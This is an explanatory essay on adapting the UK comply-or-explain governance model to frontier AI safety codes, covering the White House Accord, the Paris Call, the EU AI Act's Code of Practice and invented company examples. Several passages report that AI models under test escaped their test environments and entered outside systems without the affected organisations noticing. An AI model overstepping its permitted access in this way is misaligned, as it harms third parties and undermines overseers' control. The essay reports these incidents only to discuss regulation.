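# Comply-or-explain codes for frontier AI safety

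## Why safety codes miss the developers that do not sign

Comply or explain is a method of regulating companies that lies between a voluntary code and a binding rule. The UK has applied it to companies on its stock market since the 1990s. The case for extending it to companies that build advanced AI begins with a gap in the safety codes some of them have signed. These codes do nothing about companies that do not sign.

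Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Statutes usually identify them by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. A code is a written set of recommended practices that is not binding in itself. A developer that has formally committed to a code is a signatory to it, and any other developer is a non-signatory. A company can be a signatory to one code and a non-signatory to another, and a non-signatory may still follow every practice in the code.

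### Voluntary and mandatory practice

A safety practice is voluntary when a company can drop it without breaking a law. It is mandatory when a law requires it and a regulator or court can penalise companies that don't comply.

US federal policy on frontier AI has relied on voluntary commitments. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces this approach to July and September 2023, when President Biden brokered safety commitments from leading AI companies. Such agreements are attractive because the companies that understand the technology best can help write them and can revise them quickly if a new danger appears. But a voluntary code binds only the companies that join it, and its effect on those companies depends on whether they keep their word.

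A mandatory rule covers every company that meets the statute's definition, including those that would never have volunteered. But a legislature has to write the rule before anyone knows which practices work. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A statute written a few years earlier could easily have prescribed other tests and missed this behavior. An analysis in the National Law Review warns that a framework that prescribes every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that rules written before any harm occurs tend to be too prescriptive and to hold back innovation.

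A legislature can reduce the problem with a broad law that requires effective controls and independent testing but lets the company choose the technique. According to the National Law Review analysis, such a law should age better than a technical specification. That is probably right, but a broad law has some of the weakness of a voluntary code, because a developer with inadequate controls can call them effective and a regulator has little basis for disputing the claim. California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless passed binding laws, while the federal bills that Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie surveys have not yet passed.

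### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary code in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page text, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

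The commitments, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, form four layers. The bottom layer consists of internal controls that a company uses to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The text specifically mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team then confirms that the controls work and that the company repairs any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives the internal and external reports and must ensure that someone acts on them.

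This structure is familiar in banking and other regulated industries, but the Accord contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. According to the National Law Review analysis, it also sets no qualifications for auditors, specifies no testing methods and does not require companies to publish audit results. A company may therefore choose and pay its own auditor, and withhold an unfavourable report, without breaching the text. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

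The original text had no timetable either. The administration supplied one on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by the January date. The dates make it easier to check whether the signatories keep their promises, but they don't apply to developers that did not sign.

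At the December meeting, the White House listed the same six companies, with xAI now under the name of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Both companies train large models of their own. The list also includes no European or Chinese developers, such as Mistral in France or DeepSeek in China.

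Severe terms probably don't explain why some people at the lunch did not join the Accord. It contained no penalties, and one of the largest developers wrote it. Stan relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg conceived the Accord and circulated a draft before the lunch, and that Huang gathered support among the guests. Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

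A developer can also stay out of the Accord without opposing codes in general. Microsoft did not sign the Accord, but on 9 November it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten AI companies and six countries agreed at a meeting that President Macron of France hosted. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta, which signed the Accord, did not sign in Paris.

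| Developer | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed |
| Cohere | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Did not sign |

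Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts. The second code covers some developers that the first missed but misses others, and a customer who wants to compare Google with Microsoft has no common set of commitments to use.

### What a signature exposes a company to

Signing also changes a company's legal position in a way that discourages it from signing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* summarises the FTC's test for deception, which dates from a 1983 policy statement. The FTC must find a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, which in practice means important enough to affect what the consumer does.

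If a signatory tells the public that an outside auditor checks its controls but never hires one, that statement is a representation that would mislead customers who took it at face value. The FTC could argue that some of them bought the product partly because of it. The Cato Institute says more generally that publishing the commitments could allow the FTC to punish labs that break them. A company that never signed has made no such statement, so the FTC would have no representation on which to base a deception claim.

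It is uncertain how much legal risk a signatory faces. Words such as "robust" are open to interpretation, and a defence lawyer would argue that no ordinary consumer chooses a chatbot because of a one-page pledge. But the signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which supports an argument that the promise was material. The FTC has also continued to pursue companies for false statements about their AI products, even as it has cut back on cases about what those products can do, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

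The signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards can also expose them to antitrust claims, because they are competitors agreeing on how to run their businesses. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A company that stays away from the meetings faces less of this risk.

Refusing to sign, by contrast, does not by itself expose a company to liability. Microsoft and Amazon are still liable for any false statements in their own safety policies, they must obey the state laws that apply to them, and the FTC can use its separate power against unfair practices on any company. But that power depends on harm, and failing to make a promise is not harm. Ferguson argued in a 2024 dissent, which Zweifel-Keegan discusses in *A view from DC*, that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could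 not avoid. On that reading, the FTC could not use this power against a developer for skipping a safety test until the developer's model hurt someone.

Courts might eventually hold some developers to a code they did not sign. The Cato Institute imagines a new frontier lab that disregards the Accord because it never signed, and suggests that judges could come to treat the Accord as an industry standard with something like the force of custom. The institute concedes that this would have to be litigated and that adoption could lag in the meantime.

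Six companies signed in spite of these risks, so they must have expected some benefit. Two likely benefits are influence over the wording and goodwill with an administration that prefers self-policing to legislation. Both go mainly to firms that are already part of the discussions. The Cato Institute points out that smaller developers had no say in rules that may eventually govern them, which gives newcomers less reason to feel bound by them.

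### Free-riding

A non-signatory may also benefit from its rivals' good behaviour without sharing the cost, which economists call free-riding. In a hypothetical example, six developers each consider running a safety test that costs $3 million, and each test raises public confidence in AI, which is worth $1 million to every one of the six. If all of them test, each gains $6 million and finishes $3 million ahead. If one skips the test, it gains $5 million and pays nothing, while the other five each finish only $2 million ahead. Skipping leaves a developer $2 million better off whatever the others do. If all six reason this way, they run no tests and gain nothing.

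The example leaves out a test's value to the developer that runs it, which can be large, since a developer that finds a fault before release may avoid a lawsuit or a lost customer. Free-riding is a more serious problem where the harm from a missing test falls on strangers, as in the break-ins of summer 2026. PYMNTS reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside systems during testing and that some of the affected organisations never noticed. Organisations that do not know of an intrusion cannot complain about it, so the developer faces few consequences.

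Both of those developers later signed the Accord, so whether a company signed does not prove that its record is good or bad. This includes Microsoft, which did not sign. A company might stay out to save the cost of a test, or because it already runs a better test than the code recommends. Neither the Accord nor the Paris Call requires a non-signatory to explain why it did not sign.

Comply or explain is a third choice. A law would require every frontier developer to report on a single code, stating for each practice either that it follows the practice or why it does not. The law would not require developers to adopt the practices.

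## How the UK rule works

The UK adopted comply or explain after a series of company scandals. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury, a former chairman of Cadbury Schweppes. Polly Peck, a large British company, had recently become insolvent after years of false accounts. While the committee was at work, regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International over widespread fraud. Then the publisher Robert Maxwell died, and it emerged that he had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds.

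The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) traced the public's loss of confidence to loose accounting standards, the lack of a clear framework for boards to review their own controls, and competition for clients, which made it hard for auditors to stand up to them. The committee's main remedy was a three-page Code of Best Practice. Its recommendations included appointing at least three non-executive directors (board members who do not manage the business) and setting up an audit committee. Well-run companies already followed most of these practices. About two-thirds of the 250 largest listed companies, for example, had an audit committee.

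### Why the committee chose a code

The Cadbury Committee decided against asking Parliament to turn these practices into law because it expected boards to treat a statute as a minimum standard and to follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. A code could describe the best existing practice, and shareholders could then press other companies to adopt it. A code could also accommodate companies in unusual circumstances. Smaller companies that could not yet follow every recommendation could explain why, although the committee expected them to work towards full compliance.

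The committee also warned companies that legislation would probably follow if they ignored the code. It thought a few years under the code would help even then, because lawmakers would know which practices had worked.

The London Stock Exchange planned to make a compliance statement a continuing obligation for every listed company registered in the UK. Without this duty, the code would have had the same weakness as the White House Accord, because a company could have ignored it without saying so. The committee asked for the first statements in reports on financial years ending after 30 June 1993. A company had to state whether it complied with the code, and identify and give reasons for any areas where it did not. The Exchange would enforce this duty like its other listing obligations, if necessary by publishing a formal censure.

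Later committees added to the code. Sir Richard Greenbury's 1995 report dealt with executive pay, and in 1998 Sir Ronald Hampel's committee proposed merging the existing recommendations into a single Combined Code. Further changes followed the collapse of the American energy company Enron and the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the FRC issued the text as the UK Corporate Governance Code. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (January 2024), the current edition, has five sections covering leadership and purpose, the division of responsibilities, the composition of the board, audit and internal control, and pay. Most of it applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025.

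### Who writes, who compels and who judges

The FRC writes the Code, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires companies to report against it, and shareholders decide whether what the companies report is good enough. The FRC is a company limited by guarantee. The FCA is the statutory regulator of UK financial markets and makes the listing rules under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a job it took over from the Stock Exchange. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) states that the Listing Rules require the reporting, but "consideration of the content is for the shareholders".

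The Code contains principles, which are broad aims, and provisions, which are specific practices that support them. Under Principle F, for example, the chair of the board should show objective judgement throughout their time in the post. Provision 19 supports this with a nine-year limit.

The FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* sets different reporting duties for principles and provisions. Under UK Listing Rule 6.6.6R(5), a company must state how it has applied the principles, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. The rule does not give the company the option of leaving a principle out and explaining why.

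Rule 6.6.6R(6) deals with provisions and contains the comply-or-explain choice. The company must state either that it complied with all the relevant provisions throughout the accounting period or that it did not. If it did not, it must set out:

- which provisions it failed to comply with;
- how long the failure lasted, if the provision imposes a continuing requirement;
- its reasons for not complying.

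A company must state whether it complied with the provisions throughout the year, so one that followed a provision for only eleven months cannot claim full compliance. If its audit committee was one member short between March and June, the company has to report those months and explain the vacancy.

The rule sets no standard for the reasons a company gives. A company does not have to prove that its alternative works as well as the provision, or promise to comply later. The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) recommends that companies discuss the risks of a departure and how long it will last, but this is only guidance.

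Outside checks on the statement are also limited. Under the listing rules, auditors must review the parts that relate to Provision 6 and Provisions 24 to 29 before the company publishes its report. These provisions mainly concern audit, risk and internal control. Auditors don't have to review what a company reports about how long its chair has served.

### Which companies the rule covers

A company's duty depends on where and how its shares trade. The main group is commercial companies with a full listing of their ordinary shares. The FCA calls this group the equity shares (commercial companies) category. Foreign companies in this category have the same duty as British ones.

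| Type of company | Duty to report on governance |
|---|---|
| Commercial companies category, British or foreign | Must report against the UK Code |
| Closed-ended investment funds | Must report against the UK Code, with adjustments |
| Shell companies, secondary listings of foreign companies, and companies in the transition category | No duty to report against the UK Code, but must publish a governance statement |
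| Companies on AIM, the Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies | Must report against a recognised code that they choose |
| Private companies | No duty under the listing rules, though a separate regulation covers the largest |

The transition category holds companies that had a lighter form of listing before the FCA reorganised its rules in July 2024. The FCA's *Corporate governance statements* (2024) may still require a governance statement from companies that the main rule does not cover. The statement must refer to any code that the company is subject to or has chosen to apply. Investors can then see which code a company uses, but they may find it hard to compare companies that use different codes.

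AIM companies have a similar choice. Many use the code of the Quoted Companies Alliance (QCA), which represents smaller public companies. Focusrite, which makes audio equipment, assesses itself against the code's ten principles in its *QCA Code Review FY24* (2024). A British company can therefore avoid the UK Code by listing on AIM or staying private. Anyone designing a rule for AI developers would have to decide whether to let them avoid it in similar ways.

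### Departures, missing reasons and false claims

A company that departs from a provision and gives its reasons has complied with the listing rule. Neither the FRC nor the FCA can penalise it for the departure. Shareholders who dislike the arrangement can complain to the board, vote against directors or sell their shares.

If the company discloses the departure but gives no reason, it breaches the listing rule, which requires both, as Flockhart explains in *Corporate Reporting* (2026). Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA can fine the company, fine a director who was knowingly involved, or publish a censure. But the company has broken the law only by leaving out the reason, and a single vague sentence would probably have met the duty, because the rule doesn't set a standard for the quality of the reason. The penalties are therefore useful when a company gives no reason, but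 much less so when it gives a weak one.

A false claim of full compliance is more serious. It breaches the same listing rule even if the company made an honest mistake, because the company has failed to identify the provision it did not follow. If a director knew the statement was untrue, or was reckless about whether it was true, investors who relied on it and lost money may be able to sue the company. A person who knowingly misleads investors to influence their trading can also face criminal charges. An investor would struggle to show that a false statement about, say, a chair's length of service caused a loss. False statements about financial controls are riskier for a company, since failed controls can directly cause the share price to fall.

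In its 2026 guidance, the FRC says it found several companies that claimed full compliance but had not disclosed a clear departure from the Code. It warns that such errors lead readers to doubt the rest of the annual report. Some of these companies may have misread a provision, but investors who relied on the statement would still have been misled.

A company in the commercial companies category must publish a statement about the Code every year and is liable if the statement is false. An AI developer, by contrast, can avoid liability for broken promises by not signing a safety code.

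### The FRC's limited powers

The FRC can revise the Code and publish guidance. Each year it reviews a sample of 100 annual reports and publishes what it finds, including examples of good practice. It can also discipline auditors and ask a court to order corrections to defective accounts. It cannot fine a company for departing from the Code or for giving poor reasons.

Successive governments planned to replace the FRC with a stronger regulator after the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018. AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* describes a bill that would have created the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA) and extended the strictest audit rules to large private companies. ARGA would have had clearer powers to oversee company directors as well as auditors, according to *ARGA no more?* by the law firm Kennedys.

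The government dropped the plan in January 2026. The minister responsible, Blair McDougall, gave three reasons in his *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (2026): some of the measures would have raised costs for business when the government's priority was growth, reform was less urgent because audit had improved since Carillion, and parliamentary time was short. He still intended to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing" when time allowed, but gave no date.

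Current policy points towards lighter reporting. From September to November 2026 the government consulted on *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026), a paper by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. One of its corporate governance proposals, summarised in Mondaq's *Corporate Reporting*, would move the required governance disclosures out of the annual report. The FCA has also begun reviewing overlaps between its transparency rules, company law and the Code, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate law update* (2026). None of this would abolish comply or explain, but companies may soon publish their explanations outside the annual report.

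### An example: the chair who stays too long

Provision 19 recommends that a chair leave within nine years of first joining the board. It reflects a concern that the Cadbury Committee raised in 1992, that non-executive directors may lose some of their independence if they stay too long. The Committee recommended only fixed terms and no automatic reappointment. Provision 19 allows a limited extension to help a company arrange the succession, provided the company explains it clearly. It is one of the provisions that companies most often depart from, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate law update* (2026).

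Aldermoor plc is an invented manufacturer whose financial year is the calendar year. Its chair joined the board on 1 April 2017, so her nine years end on 31 March 2026. The chief executive is about to retire, and the board does not want to replace both leaders at once, so it would like the chair to stay until the shareholders' annual meeting in May 2028.

The other directors discuss the matter without her in late 2025. They consider appointing a new chair immediately but decide the company would lose too much experience. They then speak to the largest shareholders. The listing rule does not require this consultation, but the FRC advises that it is always beneficial. Some shareholders support the plan. Others would accept only one extra year, not two, but the board keeps to its plan.

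Aldermoor publishes its report on 2026 in March 2027 and cannot claim full compliance. To satisfy Rule 6.6.6R(6), it states that it did not comply with Provision 19 from 1 April to 31 December 2026 and explains that it wanted to avoid two changes of leadership at once. If it follows the FRC's guidance, it also acknowledges the risk that a long-serving chair will be too close to management. It might add that another independent director now leads the review of the chair's performance, and that the chair will leave in May 2028. The company must separately state, under Rule 6.6.6R(5), how it has applied the principles, including the one on the chair's objective judgement.

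In May 2027 the chair stands for re-election along with the other directors. Suppose 78% of the votes are for her and 22% against. She keeps her post, because she needs only a simple majority. But Provision 4 of the Code applies when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation. The company should then say how it will consult shareholders about their reasons, and report back within six months. Aldermoor could depart from Provision 4 as well, if it explained why.

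If most of the votes had gone against her, she would have lost her seat on the board. Shareholders therefore have a power over the chair that neither the FRC nor the FCA has in this case. But it is a blunt power, because they vote on the person and not on the explanation. An investor who admires the chair but finds the explanation weak must either approve both or vote against someone they want to keep.

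After the vote, Aldermoor must disclose the departure from the code again in its report on 2027, and once more for the months before the chair leaves in 2028. If she were still chair in 2029, investors could see that she had stayed past the date the board gave them.

### How a new practice enters the Code

Provision 29, on internal controls, shows how the FRC can introduce a practice that companies do not yet follow. Internal controls are checks, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment, that a company uses to prevent errors, fraud and other failures.

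The 1992 report had already recommended that directors make a statement on the effectiveness of their controls and that auditors report on it. A stronger proposal followed Carillion's collapse. In 2023 the FRC consulted on a wide set of changes to the Code, and in November it dropped more than half of them but kept the one on internal controls. Better Regulation's *Revised UK Corporate Governance Code and guidance* attributes the cuts to consultation feedback, the FRC's new policy objectives and the government's campaign against red tape. The dropped changes included proposals to expand the provisions on diversity, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

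The resulting Provision 29 applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, a year later than the rest of the 2024 edition. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* sets out what a board must do to comply:

- monitor the company's risk management and internal controls, and review how effective they are;
- describe in the annual report how it carried out this work;
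- declare whether the company's material controls were effective on the date of the balance sheet;
- describe any material controls that were not, and what the company has done or will do to fix them.

The Code does not define a material control, so each board has to draw up its own list. FRC guidance suggests including controls over fraud, critical computer systems and risks that could threaten the company's survival. A board can therefore cover the risks that matter most in its industry, but it can also choose a short list of controls that it is confident will pass.

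The United States has a stricter rule for a narrower set of controls. According to the FRC's overview of both systems, the US rule makes the chief executive and chief financial officer responsible for compliance, an accounting firm must attest to management's assessment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the rule. The US rule covers only controls over financial reporting, while the UK declaration also covers operational and compliance controls but requires no attestation. A UK auditor must read the declaration and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts or the audit's findings, but does not test the controls separately.

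No statute requires the declaration. A company can decline to make it and explain why, but few seem likely to do so. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that more than half of the companies in its sample mentioned the new provision before it took effect. A year later, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 92 out of 100 companies reported preparing for it. These preparations do not prove that controls have improved, and most companies will not publish their first declarations until 2027.

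The process was not especially quick, with about three years between the final text of January 2024 and the first declarations. The Code was still quicker than legislation, because the government's audit bill had not reached Parliament eight years after Carillion collapsed.

### The case for flexibility and the reply

Defenders of the design argue that a bank with 50,000 employees and a small mining company may need different boards, and that even a well-run company can temporarily fall short of a requirement. The FRC gives the example of a director who resigns without notice and leaves the board with too few independent members. Under a binding rule, the company would be breaking the law until it found a replacement, and might rush to appoint someone unsuitable. Under the Code, it can explain the gap and take time to choose well. For this reason, the FRC regards a good explanation as evidence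 of better governance than box-ticking.

Codes are also easier to revise than statutes. The Cadbury Committee asked its sponsors to appoint a successor by June 1995 to examine how far companies had complied and whether the code needed updating. Companies' explanations can help with revision, because a provision probably needs to change if dozens of companies depart from it for the same good reason. A binding rule produces less of this information, because companies that find it unsuitable must either follow it or hide that they do not.

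The same flexibility can also let weak practice continue. A nine-year limit is most useful when a chair has dominated the board for twelve years, yet that same board decides whether the chair should stay and writes the explanation. Shareholders see only the board's account of its discussion. Where one shareholder holds most of the votes, the others have little power to object.

Companies may often depart from Provision 19's nine-year limit on chairs' tenure because the limit is arbitrary, or because boards find it uncomfortable to replace their chairs. Companies can cite continuity and experience in either case, so the FRC cannot tell from the explanations alone whether to relax the provision or defend it.

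The UK has always kept some duties mandatory alongside its comply-or-explain code. When the Cadbury Committee recommended a statement on internal controls, it noted that the Companies Act already required directors to keep adequate accounting records. A company could explain why it had not published the statement, but it still had to keep the records.

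## How comply or explain differs from current AI safety laws

Frontier developers already have legal duties to report on safety in the European Union and California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Parts of these laws look like comply or explain. In the EU, for instance, a developer that refuses to sign the official code has to show the regulator what it does instead. Four questions help to tell the regimes apart:

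1. Must every company in the class report?
2. Do they all report against one common code?
3. May a company lawfully depart from a practice in the code?
4. Who judges its reasons?

For the UK listing rule, the answers to the first three questions are yes, and shareholders judge the reasons. A regime needs all three yes answers to count as comply or explain, but the fourth answer can vary. A regulator could read the explanations in place of shareholders, but once it can reject a reason and fine the company, the rule works much more like an ordinary legal requirement. The White House Accord fails on the first question because companies that did not sign it do not have to report anything under it.

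### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

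A company that puts such a model on the EU market is a provider. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires a provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties apply whether or not the provider has signed a code.

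The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a provider can meet the duties. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. A provider can therefore follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, or can show this in some other way.

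The Code is much more specific than the Act. For example, it recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before its release. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the Code with the American state laws in a summary updated in July 2026.

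Following the Code does not prove that a provider has obeyed the Act. EU product law often grants a "presumption of conformity" to a company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by a European standards body at the Commission's request. The regulator must treat the company as compliant on the points the standard covers unless it has evidence to the contrary. Article 53 gives this presumption only to harmonised standards, although some commentators attach it to the Code. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) reads the Act the same way. The Commission could in theory monitor a provider's work under the Code and still find a breach of the Act, although it would struggle to explain why it had called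 the Code adequate.

Signatories get some practical advantages. The Commission has promised to focus on checking whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out.

### What a non-signatory must show

The Act itself has only one sentence about providers that neither follow an approved code nor comply with a harmonised standard. They must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55 repeats this for models with systemic risk.

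In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says it expects a non-signatory to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could therefore explain itself in a different format, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

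The table below shows part of a gap analysis by Tarnfield, an invented developer that has not signed the Code.

| The Code | Tarnfield's practice | Tarnfield's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test a new frontier model | An internal team tests it and reports to the board | The team found the same dangerous capabilities as outside testers when both examined the previous model |
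| Evaluators have at least twenty business days before release | The team has ten | Automated tools complete every planned test in six |
| The company reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days | The same | No gap |

This is very close to a comply-or-explain statement, because Tarnfield goes through a common code, admits where it departs from it and gives a reason each time. But the AI Office can disagree with those reasons. For example, it might accept the shorter testing period but decide that the internal team is too close to management to replace outsiders.

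The two systems also differ in the reasons they accept. Tarnfield might skip outside testing because it would delay a release by a month. Under a rule like the UK's, giving that reason would be enough. In the EU, Tarnfield would still have to prove that its own tests were good enough, because wanting to avoid a delay doesn't show that the company has its model's risks under control.

Providers can also be fined for a poor answer. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, ignoring a request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete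 or misleading information, even if the provider was only negligent. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The EU system is weaker than the UK's in one respect. A UK listed company publishes its explanation, while a developer that has not signed the EU Code sends its gap analysis to the AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets. Customers and investors may never see the analysis, in which case they cannot put pressure on a developer that gives poor reasons. Even signatories, according to METR, have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

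### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The Commission says the AI Office's first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", with the formal powers in reserve. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a further regulation that came into force on 10 August governs how providers give access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it runs a case that may end in a fine.

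The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

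According to the Mondaq article, one set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring of models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients when she spoke to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

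The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking that it need not reply. The Act does allow voluntary simple requests, but according to Mondaq, these apply to certain AI systems and not to general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model must supply the information and can be fined if it does not.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that every company had answered the safety questions by early November. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed. Both companies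 had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Both companies have signed the Code's safety chapter, so a signature does not protect a developer from further questions. It is unclear how far the case has gone. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating the two companies, and added that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. But in November Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and investigations as a possibility, which suggests that no formal case had begun. The lawyers may have an argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before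 putting them on the market, and the incidents happened during testing. None of these reports mentions a fine.

Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but it does not specify that the testers must come from outside the company. The Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". The Code does call for outside evaluators, but makes an exception for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

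Mätzler thinks the August requests show that the AI Office similarly expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That wording makes the Code the benchmark, whereas the Act's benchmark is its own list of duties. If the Commission enforces the Act this way, a non-signatory such as Tarnfield will have less freedom to depart from the Code than Article 55 appears to give it. Only a court can settle the point, and a company may prefer hiring outside testers to spending years in litigation.

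### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His criticism has some basis on outside testing, where the Code goes further than Article 55 expressly requires. But his objection explains only why Meta did not sign and has no bearing on whether it meets the Act's own duties.

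Meta must show the AI Office how it evaluates any model with systemic risk, reduces the risks, secures the model against theft and reports serious incidents. It must also show how it meets the documentation and copyright duties. It must give technical information to companies that build on its models and publish a summary of its training content. A provider that releases a model openly can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

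Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into line with the EU AI Act. This delay covers Meta's older models, but its newer ones already have to comply.

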